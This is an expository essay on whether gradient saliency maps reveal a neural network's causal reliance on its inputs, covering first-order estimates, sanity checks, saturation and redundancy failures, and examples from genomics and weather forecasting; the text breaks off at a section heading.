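# Gradient saliency and causal necessity: what input gradients show about a network's reliance on its inputs, and how the answer depends on representation

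## What a saliency map measures and what causal necessity means

A gradient saliency map scores each input of a neural network by how strongly one of the outputs responds to a very small change in that input. For a photograph, the map is an image of the same shape, brightest where the output is most sensitive. People often read a bright region as the part of the photograph that the network needed for its answer. This is a causal claim, because it implies that the answer would have been different if the region had been different. Judging the claim requires knowing what a gradient measures and what "needed" means.

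### From network to map

A trained network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers, the input coordinates, and returns one score for each class. For a colour photograph, the coordinates are the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) writes the network as a function S from d input numbers to C class scores. The score S_c for class c is its logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

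The partial derivative of a logit with respect to coordinate i is the rate at which the logit changes when coordinate i alone changes:

∂S_c/∂x_i = limit, as h shrinks to 0, of [S_c(x with x_i raised by h) − S_c(x)] / h

If this rate is 3 for some pixel, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. We can't infer the effect of raising it by 1 from this rate unless the function is linear over that distance. The input gradient is the list of all d partial derivatives at one input.

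Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the network on the input and stores its intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the chosen logit and works towards the input, multiplying at each layer by that layer's own derivative (the chain rule of calculus), and yields every partial derivative at once. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a ReLU whose input was 1 passes an incoming derivative of 0.4 back unchanged, while one whose input was −1 passes back zero. Covering each patch of an image in turn instead takes hundreds of runs for a single picture, as Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps*, and speed is a large part of why gradient methods spread.

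Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the recipe for drawing the map. They began with a linear score, a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the input gradient at I₀

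They took the absolute value of each entry of w. A colour pixel has three entries, so they kept the largest of the three absolute values. A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 therefore gets the value 0.7. This removes the sign, so a pixel that would lower the score if brightened looks the same as one that would raise it. Some later displays use two colours to show the sign.

Simonyan and his co-authors credited the underlying technique to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009). Earlier methods had mostly ranked inputs for a whole dataset. To explain a single case, Baehrens and his co-authors took the gradient of the predicted class probability at that case. In one example, a classifier separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species. The gradients indicate that flowers of one species are not *versicolor* because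 their petals are too small, and that flowers of the other are not because their petals are too large. A single importance score for petal size would not show this difference. The paper also notes that the gradient is zero wherever the probability is flat.

The technique is still used with language models. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for training such models, multiplies gradients by activations to find influential tokens, and describes the gradient as a local sensitivity signal. That description is exact. Simonyan and colleagues similarly wrote that large gradient entries mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They added that one can expect those pixels to lie on the object, which is a further, empirical claim.

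### Interventions, necessity and sufficiency

An intervention sets a chosen variable to another value, holds specified other variables fixed, and recomputes the output. Intervening on a network's inputs treats them as causes and the output as their effect. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adopts this view for any predictor that is fixed after training and always returns the same output for the same input.

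Questions about necessity are normally among the hardest in causal inference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The bottom rung asks whether A and B go together, the middle rung whether changing A changes B, and the top rung whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case. Whether an input was necessary for one prediction is a top-rung question. Such questions are hard in medicine, for example, because a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice to find out whether the drug was needed. The difficulty disappears for the raw inputs of a deterministic network, because anyone who has the network can run it again with the input altered. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) similarly notes that researchers can observe every variable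 of the model, so they need not predict the result of an experiment that nobody can perform.

A partial derivative is the limit of an intervention's effect on the output, divided by the intervention's size, as that size goes to zero. So a saliency map contains causal information about the network. The open question is whether this information about tiny changes, made one coordinate at a time, also predicts the effects of the replacements people have in mind when they say an input was needed.

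An input is necessary for an output, relative to a stated replacement value, if replacing it changes that output. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, call such an input a "but-for cause", because the model would have decided otherwise but for its value. A set of inputs is jointly necessary if replacing all of them changes the output, even when replacing any one does not. A set is sufficient if holding it fixed preserves the output while the other inputs vary over a stated range. These notions long predate machine learning. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) traces them through the philosophers J. L. Mackie and David Lewis to the later work of Joseph Halpern and Pearl.

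A small example shows how they can differ. Suppose a network computes the linear score s = 2x₁ + x₂ and outputs "yes" if s reaches a threshold. At the input (1, 1), s = 3. The replacement value is 0, and in the test for sufficiency, the free input can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Set x₁ to 0 (s = 1) | Set x₂ to 0 (s = 2) | Set both to 0 (s = 0) | Sufficient on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
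| 0.5 | still yes | still yes | no | x₁, and also x₂ |
| 1.5 | no | still yes | no | x₁ only |
| 2.5 | no | no | no | neither |

With the threshold at 0.5, each input is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary for the decision, though the pair is jointly necessary. At 1.5 only x₁ is individually necessary, and at 2.5 both are. The input gradient of the score is (2, 1) in every row. It correctly shows that the score is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂, but working out the table also requires the score, the threshold and the replacement value.

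Every claim of necessity therefore has to specify three things.

Whether an input is necessary depends on which output we consider. Both inputs are necessary for the score in all three rows, because setting either to 0 changes s. Whether they are necessary for the decision depends on the threshold. The decision is a step function of the score, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Saliency maps are therefore computed from a score or a probability, even when the reader wants to know about the decision.

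**The replacement value.** In the middle row, x₁ is necessary relative to 0 but not relative to 0.5, because replacing it with 0.5 leaves s at 2. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes no sense without specifying what the input should be instead. The replacement can also be a distribution of values. Chen and colleagues prefer this because, they argue, a single value cannot represent how a model typically behaves once a condition fails. In their simulations, an estimate based on one draw from each side sometimes gave high scores to the wrong region, and using more draws fixed this.

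**Necessity depends on what is held fixed.** In the top row, x₁ is not necessary while x₂ stays at 1. If the input is (1, 0) instead, x₁ is necessary because x₂ no longer keeps the score above 0.5 without it.

Practical explanation methods involve the same choices. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 existing methods and found that each one specifies how to remove an input, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarise the effects, for instance by removing inputs singly or in many combinations. Definitions of necessity also vary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) counts a set of inputs as necessary only if replacing it with random values brings the average output close to the model's average output when it has no information about the input. By that standard, an input whose removal only slightly lowers the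 score is not necessary. The plain definition, under which any change in the stated output counts, is easier to compare with gradients, but it makes necessity for a score very easy to satisfy.

### Reliance, information and causes in the world

Three claims about an input sound alike, but each can be true without the others. The first is that the network relies on the input, meaning that some replacement of it would change the network's output. The second is that the input is informative about the label, meaning that knowing it helps predict the label. The third is that the input causes the label in the world.

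Janzing and colleagues give an example in which an input carries information about the output but the network doesn't rely on it. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and the network computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Anyone who sees x₂ can predict the output perfectly, but changing x₂ alone does not change the output. The partial derivative with respect to x₂ is zero, which correctly indicates that the network does not rely on x₂.

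Conversely, an input can help a model even though, on its own, it is unrelated to what the model predicts (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI needs formalization*). Suppose blood pressure depends on both a disease and age, and age is unrelated to the disease. A good model for predicting the disease will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. In the paper's simplest version, the first input is X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the quantity to predict and the second input, X₂, is independent noise. The best linear model adds the two inputs and recovers Y exactly. Its gradient is (1, 1), so a saliency map gives the noise X₂ as much weight as X₁, which contains the signal.

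Haufe and his co-authors count this against gradient methods and most competing methods, because a doctor or an auditor will assume that a highlighted input is connected with the disease. That is a fair warning to users, but the gradient still describes the network correctly. For example, let Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so that X₁ = −2 and the model returns 1. If X₂ changes to 0 while X₁ stays at −2, the model returns −2, so the network relies on X₂. But if X₁ responds as it would in the world, it becomes 1, and the output stays at 1. Haufe and his co-authors have this second intervention in mind when they describe the model as unaffected by X₂. The two results are consistent, because the first intervention holds X₁ fixed and the second lets it change.

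A model can rely on an input that does not cause the outcome in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of ice cream and drowning. A model trained on summer and winter data may predict more drownings when someone raises the ice cream sales figure and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The sales are informative and the model relies on them, but banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. Cheng and colleagues prove that a nonzero average effect on the model identifies the direct causes of the outcome under strict conditions. Among these conditions, the data must include every direct cause, no input may be a consequence of the outcome, and the model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly.

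Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from this ambiguity. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, are concerned with causal effects that depend on how the data arose, and they call all gradient-based methods associational. Janzing and colleagues are concerned with the computer program itself, whatever holds outside it, and they insist that inputs cause outputs. Whether saliency maps reveal causal necessity is a question about the program, and so about the network's reliance on its inputs.

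### Representation and the four views

For a given network and prediction, we still have to choose which variables to treat as the inputs. A representation is a choice of variables for describing an input, output or internal state, such as pixels, frequencies, or letters each coded as a row of zeros with a single one. A re-encoding changes the representation invertibly and adjusts the network so that every prediction stays the same. Some re-encodings, but not all, change the saliency map.

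Researchers hold four views on how useful saliency maps are. The most favourable is that gradients are good evidence of what a network uses, because they estimate the effects of interventions with a fraction of the computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, describes them as fast first-order proxies for those effects. A stricter view is that only interventions can show necessity, since a gradient can be near zero where the output has levelled off or where one input backs up another. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), however, a complete account of n interacting components would take 2ⁿ runs of the network. A third view is that the gradient becomes informative once the input is measured against a stated baseline, such as a black image. The fourth is that the problem lies in the choice of variables, and that the same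 gradient taken in a better representation would give a trustworthy map.

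## The view that gradients are good evidence of what a network uses

A gradient gives causal information about the effects of very small changes to the input. Supporters of gradient saliency argue that it is also a good guide to the effects of ordinary-sized changes, and that no other method gives as much information for so little computation.

### The first-order estimate

Let f be one output of a network, such as a logit, x an input, and d a list of changes to that input, one per coordinate. As the input moves in a straight line from x to x + d, the output changes at a rate equal to the gradient at the current point times d, summed over the coordinates. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives an exact formula:

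f(x + d) = f(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + td) · d dt

If the gradient hardly varies along the line, we can use its value at the starting point throughout. This gives the first-order Taylor estimate:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · d

When we replace a single input xᵢ with another value rᵢ, only one entry of d is nonzero, and the estimated effect is (rᵢ − xᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. One gradient therefore lets us estimate the effect of replacing any single input with any value.

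For a linear function the gradient is the same everywhere, so the estimate is exact for a change of any size. Much of the appeal of gradients comes from this case, because a linear network's gradients would be its coefficients, as The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* points out. For a smooth nonlinear function the estimate is good when the change is small. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error is at most L|d|²/2, so halving the change cuts this bound to a quarter. In a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums, each logit is piecewise linear, and the estimate is exact until the change is large enough to switch some unit on or off.

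The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂ has gradient (2, 3) at the input (1, 1). If x₁ rises by 0.1, the linear estimate from the gradient is that the output rises by 0.2, and it actually rises by 0.21. If x₁ is set to 0, the estimated drop is 2 but the actual drop is 1. If x₂ is set to 0, the estimated and actual drops are both 3. The gradient therefore overstates the effect of removing x₁ by a factor of two, but a saliency map offers only a ranking of the inputs, and the gradient ranks these two correctly.

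Genomics provides a harder test, because nobody can change a letter of DNA by a small amount. Networks that read DNA or RNA usually take each letter as four numbers, three zeros and a single one. Mutating position i from letter j to letter b turns a one into a zero and a zero into a one, so the estimated effect is a difference between two partial derivatives:

effect of the mutation ≈ ∂f/∂x_ib − ∂f/∂x_ij

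*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* explains that one forward and one backward pass can estimate the effects of all 3L single-letter mutations in a sequence of L letters. For 600 letters, this replaces 1,800 separate runs. In *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) compared these estimates with the results of running the network on every mutated sequence. The two sets of scores were about as similar as the mutation scores of different models are to each other. This is encouraging for a change as large as a whole letter, but similarity between models is a loose standard for judging what one particular network relied on, since two networks can make similar predictions and rely on different letters.

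### Adjoint sensitivity and the cost of a map

Meteorologists used the same calculation long before anyone drew saliency maps. A weather model starts from the state of the atmosphere, meaning the temperature, wind and humidity at every grid point, and computes later states step by step. Suppose a forecaster wants to know which parts of the initial state mattered most for tomorrow's wind speed over one region. Near a given forecast, time step k acts on small changes like a matrix M_k, so a small initial change d becomes M_n ⋯ M₂M₁d after n steps. If g is the gradient of the regional wind speed with respect to the final state, then the wind speed changes by

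g · (M_n ⋯ M₂M₁d) = (M₁ᵀM₂ᵀ ⋯ M_nᵀg) · d

The bracket on the right contains the sensitivity of the wind speed to every initial value. To compute it, a program starts with g and works backwards through the forecast, applying each transposed matrix in turn. Meteorologists call this program an adjoint model. The backward pass through a neural network does the same with the derivatives of its layers, so Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe saliency as the machine-learning analogue of adjoint sensitivity.

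Forecasters have used adjoint models to trace forecast errors back to their sources and to decide where to make extra observations. Higgs and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used one to examine a badly forecast snowstorm on the US East Coast. An adjoint model for a conventional weather simulator is hard to write and maintain, whereas standard software differentiates a neural network automatically.

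Gradients through weather networks can also improve forecasts. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes a procedure that runs the weather network GraphCast, computes the gradient of the forecast error with respect to the initial state, adjusts that state and repeats. According to Higgs and colleagues, Vonich and Hakim used gradients through GraphCast to find corrections that cut ten-day forecast errors by 86 percent. This would hardly be possible if the gradients did not indicate which changes to the input alter the output. But no single gradient has to be accurate far from the state where it was computed, because the procedure computes a new one after each adjustment.

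Using the gradient instead of changing inputs one at a time saves more computation as the number of inputs grows. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied a network that forecasts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Its input is twelve months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields on a grid, roughly 2.3 million numbers. Changing each number in turn would take about 2.3 million forward passes, while the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Researchers use the same method to estimate the effects of a network's internal components.

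### Does the map depend on the network?

However little compute a saliency map takes, it is useful only if it reflects the network. Adebayo and his co-authors doubted that all maps do, because some look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any network. They therefore devised two tests.

In the model-randomisation test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the maps for the same picture before and after. They began at the layer nearest the output and worked down until they had randomised every layer. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They applied the test to Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They measured how much each map changed using the rank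 correlation between pixel scores, with and without their signs, and two measures of image structure.

The label-randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new pictures, because the labels it learned have nothing to do with the pictures' content. Its saliency maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

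The tests covered several variants of the plain gradient. Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, which makes the maps look cleaner. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two.

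| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, outline of the object remains |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |

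Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, failed. The third row, where the gradient is multiplied by the input, was harder to judge. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, even though the rank correlation between signed scores had dropped to zero almost at once. The outline remained because multiplying by the input lets the picture show through whatever the gradient is.

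Plain gradients avoid this problem. In a linear model, for example, random weights produce a map of white noise. But in the same paper, Adebayo and his co-authors analysed a convolutional network with one small filter, a layer of ReLUs and a final sum, and found that edges appear in its gradient map even when the filter is random. The derivative at a pixel depends on the filter and on which ReLUs in the surrounding three-by-three block are on. Within a uniform patch of the picture, every block has the same pattern of active ReLUs, so every pixel gets the same derivative. At an edge the pattern differs, which makes the edge visible in the map. The outline of an object in a gradient map is therefore not enough to show that the network learned to look for the object.

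Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted that a useful map must depend on the network but objected to the model-randomisation test on causal grounds. The training task determines both what the network learns and which pictures researchers use for the test. Since the map depends on both the network and the picture, the task confounds the comparison. A picture of a handwritten digit, for instance, contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may too, because random layers still pass on much of the picture. The two maps would then look alike even if the method responded perfectly to the network's weights.

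Their remedy is to average the difference between the two maps over several tasks for the same picture x:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the map for network M, M_t is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The original test sums over standard tasks only. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks on which a trained network should attend to something that a random network would not single out.

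First they deleted the bottom half of each digit with probability one half and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On a whole digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one. They then added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99 percent accuracy, and the maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label. Finally, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a chosen group of classes, which it did with about 77 percent accuracy. Both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one not trained on this task.

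These experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but they provide only example maps, with no overall score. They do not overturn the earlier result for ordinary photographs, where guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map after Adebayo and his co-authors replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more broadly that the randomization test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

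Because of the same weakness, passing the tests is only limited evidence in favor of plain gradients. A method that filled the map with random numbers generated from the network's weights would produce maps that changed completely under both tests but contained no information about which pixels mattered. Passing shows that a map depends on the network, as any map of causal necessity must, but neither test changes a pixel to see whether the output changes.

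### Comparisons with measured interventions

A more direct test is to intervene on the inputs and compare the effects with the gradients. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) ran this test on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the transformers to forecast several variables from those variables' past values. Most of the data came from a simulator, so the true causes of each variable were known.

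The paper's main claim is about causes in the data. Let Gⱼ be the average over the data of (∂f/∂xⱼ)², where f is the best possible forecast. Wang and his co-authors prove that Gⱼ is above zero exactly when past value j is a direct cause of the variable being forecast. The proof assumes that all causes act with a delay, that the network's window is long enough to include them, that no hidden variable creates a misleading link, and, in this version of the result, that the noise is Gaussian with constant variance.

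In an appendix, they raise each input to the trained network by one standard deviation, measure the average effect on the forecasts, and compare it with a gradient-based attribution score for the same input. They describe the effects and scores as highly correlated, with closer agreement on linear data than on nonlinear data. Instead of the plain gradient, the score uses the input value times a gradient with modified rules for some layers, averaged in absolute value over many samples.

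Several features of this setting favour agreement between the two measures. The researchers rescaled every variable to mean zero and standard deviation one, so an intervention of one standard deviation changes any input by one unit. If the network is exactly linear with weight wⱼ on input j, this intervention changes the forecast by wⱼ. For Gaussian inputs, the average absolute value of input times gradient is about 0.8 × |wⱼ|. The two measures are then proportional in size, whatever weights the network has learned. A high correlation is therefore nearly guaranteed in the linear case, so the nonlinear case is more informative.

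These networks also forecast a continuous quantity and minimise squared error, so there is no softmax to flatten the response when the network is confident. The simulated variables had about three true causes each, among all the variables and time lags on offer. Most inputs therefore had almost no effect by either measure, and any score that separates the few causes from the many other inputs will correlate well with the interventions. The theorem also excludes inputs that always duplicate one another, which rules out cases where changing one input makes no difference because another duplicates it. Wang and colleagues averaged over many samples, so they tested whether an input matters in general, whereas causal necessity concerns a single prediction.

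Chen and colleagues found similar agreement with less simplified data. They trained four networks to imitate a simulation of convection, in which a fluid heated from below rises and circulates. All four forecast well, with average errors below about 12 percent after 100 steps, but comparing their gradients with those of the simulator's adjoint model revealed large differences. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, the best network scored about 0.8 and the two worst about 0.3, and one of these two was the second most accurate forecaster. Yet each network's gradient closely predicted how that network responded to perturbations of finite size, even where the network was wrong about the fluid.

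They ran a similar check on the El Niño network. They changed sea-surface temperatures and winds together, following patterns from past El Niño events, and the change in the forecast closely matched the first-order estimate. This is good evidence that gradients can predict the effect of realistic changes. But the researchers changed the inputs only at grid points where the average gradient differed significantly from zero, so the check would have missed any input that the network needs but whose gradient is near zero.

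Supporters can also cite experiments in which researchers planted shortcut words in text and the size of the gradient located them. They can point as well to networks trained to withstand small perturbations, whose saliency maps are often easier to read.

### How practitioners read the maps

Geoscientists tend to read a gradient map as a list of places where the forecast is easy to disturb. Higgs and colleagues discuss a study of the cyclone Xynthia in which Baño-Medina and co-authors compared a weather network's gradients with the adjoint of a physics-based model. In both, the main driver of the storm's intensification was the same narrow filament of moist air. Higgs and colleagues take the match as a sign that the network has learned somewhat realistic dynamics. They don't assume that gradients match the physics in general, and they also report that Tian and co-authors found GraphCast's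 gradients overstated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten, even though the software had computed those gradients exactly. Checking gradients against an independent physical model helps geoscientists distinguish claims about the network from claims about the atmosphere.

Biologists seldom have an adjoint model to check against, and they often use the map to find candidates for further study. Dey (2026), in *WTKO-CNN*, trained a network to distinguish stretches of mouse DNA that are open to regulatory proteins only in normal cells from stretches that are open only in cells lacking a particular gene. Given 600 letters of sequence, the network was right 68 to 84 percent of the time on three datasets. At each position, Dey took the gradient of the logit with respect to the four possible letters and kept the largest absolute value. She extracted short sequences around the three highest-scoring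 positions and grouped similar ones. Many of the resulting patterns matched known protein binding sites in databases. In cells lacking the gene *Ebf1*, the largest group resembled binding sites of the RUNX proteins, and Dey suggests that these proteins may compensate for the loss.

Dey introduces the score as the local sensitivity of the prediction and then reads the highest-scoring positions as the most influential. Calling a position influential is a claim about what would happen if its letter were different. By the Taylor estimate, that depends on the difference between two derivatives, but her score uses only the largest one. If all four derivatives at a position are equally large, the position scores highly even though the estimated effect of every mutation there is zero. Matches with known binding sites make her reading more plausible, since they suggest that the network responds to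 real biological patterns. Running the network on the mutated sequences would show whether it needed those patterns for a given prediction.

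## The view that only interventions can show necessity

The stricter view of saliency maps is that only rerunning a network on altered inputs can show which inputs it needed. Supporters of this view argue that a network may need an input that looks faint on the map and may not need one that looks bright. Small functions are enough to show both cases, because we can work out every intervention on them by hand.

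### Faint inputs that the network needs

The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises quickly from 0 and levels off just below 1. Its slope is 5 exp(−5x). At x = 1 the output is 0.993 and the slope is 0.034, so the first-order estimate is that setting x to 0 lowers the output by 0.034. The actual drop is the full 0.993. The estimate is too small by a factor of 29 because the function has saturated at x = 1, where the output is nearly flat but still depends on x being well above 0. The error bound for the estimate is too loose to help. The slope changes by as much as 25 per unit of x between 0 and 1, so the bound is 12.5, far more than the range of the output.

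Some inputs saturate and others don't, so gradients underestimate some inputs' effects more than others' and can rank the inputs in the wrong order. With a second input added, the function 1 − exp(−5x₁) + 0.1x₂ has gradient (0.034, 0.1) at (1, 1), so a saliency map shows x₂ about three times as bright as x₁. But setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, while setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by only 0.1.

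Saturation also makes a saliency map fainter as the evidence for an answer grows. At x = 0.1, the slope of f is 3.03, ninety times the slope at x = 1, even though removing the input at x = 0.1 lowers f by only 0.39.

Parts of real networks level off in the same way. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) points to the gates in recurrent networks, whose S-shaped functions are nearly flat at high and low inputs, and to the ReLU, whose slope is zero whenever it is off. In the paper's example, a small network with both inputs at −1 returns 0.1, and its gradient is zero because a hidden ReLU is off. With both inputs at 0, the ReLU is on and the network returns 0.5. The output at −1 is low because the ReLU is off, but the zero gradient does not show this.

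Redundancy is a separate reason for a zero gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network with one ReLU that computes

g(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 1) the inputs sum to 2, which is past the point where the output stops rising, so both partial derivatives are zero. Setting either input to 0 lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. The inputs are therefore jointly necessary, although neither is individually necessary.

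Now compare g with a function that ignores x₂:

h(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2x₁)

At (1, 1), h also returns 1 and has a gradient of zero, but setting x₁ to 0 takes h from 1 to 0, so x₁ is individually necessary. Neither the gradient nor any refinement of it can distinguish the two cases, because g equals 1 wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 and h equals 1 wherever x₁ exceeds 0.5. The two functions are therefore identical around (1, 1), and all their higher derivatives agree there too. Finding out which inputs are necessary requires testing inputs some distance away.

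Shrikumar and colleagues add a case in which each input is necessary but the gradient is nonzero for only one. At (1, 2), the function min(x₁, x₂) returns 1, and setting either input to 0 lowers the output to 0. The gradient there is (1, 0), because a small change to the larger input doesn't affect the output.

### Bright inputs that the network can do without

Suppose a network computes the score 4x₁ + x₂ and answers "yes" when the score is at least 2. At the input (0.1, 5), the score is 5.4. The gradient is (4, 1), so the saliency map shows x₁ four times as bright as x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score to 5, and the answer is still "yes". Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the score to 0.4, and the answer changes to "no".

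This score is linear, so the first-order estimate is exact and nothing has saturated. The map misleads because it shows only how much the score changes per unit of each input, and the inputs are at different distances from their replacement value. Zeroing the inputs changes x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 5. Gradient times input gives 0.4 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, which ranks them correctly. The plain map does show which input to nudge by 0.1 to move the score most.

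Multiplying the gradient by the input does not always help. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU that outputs 0 until its input x passes 10, and x − 10 after that. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 10. At x = 10.01, gradient times input therefore gives x a score of 10.01, but the output is only 0.01 and falls by just that amount when x drops to 0. The score is about a thousand times too large.

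Steepness can also come from fine ripples that hardly affect the output. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) follows the line y = x to within 0.01, and its slope is

1 + 10 cos(1000x)

which swings between −9 and 11. The ripple dominates the slope, but between any two values of x it accounts for a difference of at most 0.02. At x = 0 the slope is 11, so the first-order estimate is that raising x to 1 raises the output by 11. The actual rise is 1.008. At x = 0.00314 the slope is −9, and the estimate has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

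If the ripple has an input of its own, as in x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), the map can show x₂ ten times as bright as x₁, although no replacement for x₂ moves the output by more than 0.02. Under the plain definition of necessity, x₂ still counts as necessary for the exact score, since replacing it usually changes the score a little, but people who ask what a network needed don't have such a small change in mind. The ripple is also too fine for an ordinary image file to trace, because the smallest brightness step the file can record is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than half a cycle of the ripple.

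### A DNA pattern that gradients missed

These functions prove that the failures are possible. To test whether one occurs in a trained network, Shrikumar and colleagues built a task in which they knew what the right answer required. They generated 200-letter DNA sequences that were random except for inserted patterns. Positive sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG, and negative sequences contained only one of them, once or twice. A network that detects only one pattern cannot separate the classes, because each pattern also occurs in negative sequences.

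They trained a convolutional network with 20 filters, each 15 letters wide, followed by two fully connected layers. Given one positive and one negative sequence, the network scored the positive one higher about 91 percent of the time. For sequences it classified correctly, they compared gradient times input with their own method, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT records how much each unit's activation differs from its activation on a reference input, and passes those differences backwards through the network. DeepLIFT gave large scores to both patterns, whereas gradient times input gave a large score to CAGATG but missed GATA.

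A biologist reading the gradient scores would have concluded that only one pattern mattered, in a task where the label depends on both. One would expect this if the network had learned something like min(x₁, x₂), where only the weaker signal has a gradient. But the evidence is a plot of scores along a sequence, and Shrikumar and her co-authors did not count how often the pattern was missing from the scores. They also did not delete GATA and rerun the network, so they showed that the task required the pattern but not that the network did. The network might not need the planted GATA in every sequence, because another copy could occur by chance and substitute for it. If all four letters are equally likely, about half of all random sequences of this length contain GATA by chance. The researchers did find that most of the network's mistakes came from patterns that arose by chance in the background.

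In the 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale. They planted up to three copies each of the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, and trained one network on three tasks: whether both patterns were present, whether GATA1's was, and whether TAL1's was. In sequences that contained both, they counted the strong matches to the TAL1 pattern that got a total score of zero or less on the "both" task. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and a simpler version of DeepLIFT all produced some of these misses. A version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately produced none. Guided backpropagation times input also produced none, but it wrongly gave TAL1 credit on the task that concerned only GATA1.

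The same paper contains evidence that saturation is not a problem everywhere. In an experiment on a network trained to read handwritten digits, each method was used to choose up to 157 pixels to erase so as to turn one digit into another, and the methods were compared by how far the network's scores moved. Integrated gradients, a proposed repair for saturation, worked about as well as gradient times input. The paper concludes that saturation is probably uncommon on that dataset. How often gradients mislead therefore depends on the network and the task, and cannot be determined from the toy functions.

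### Redundancy and overdetermination

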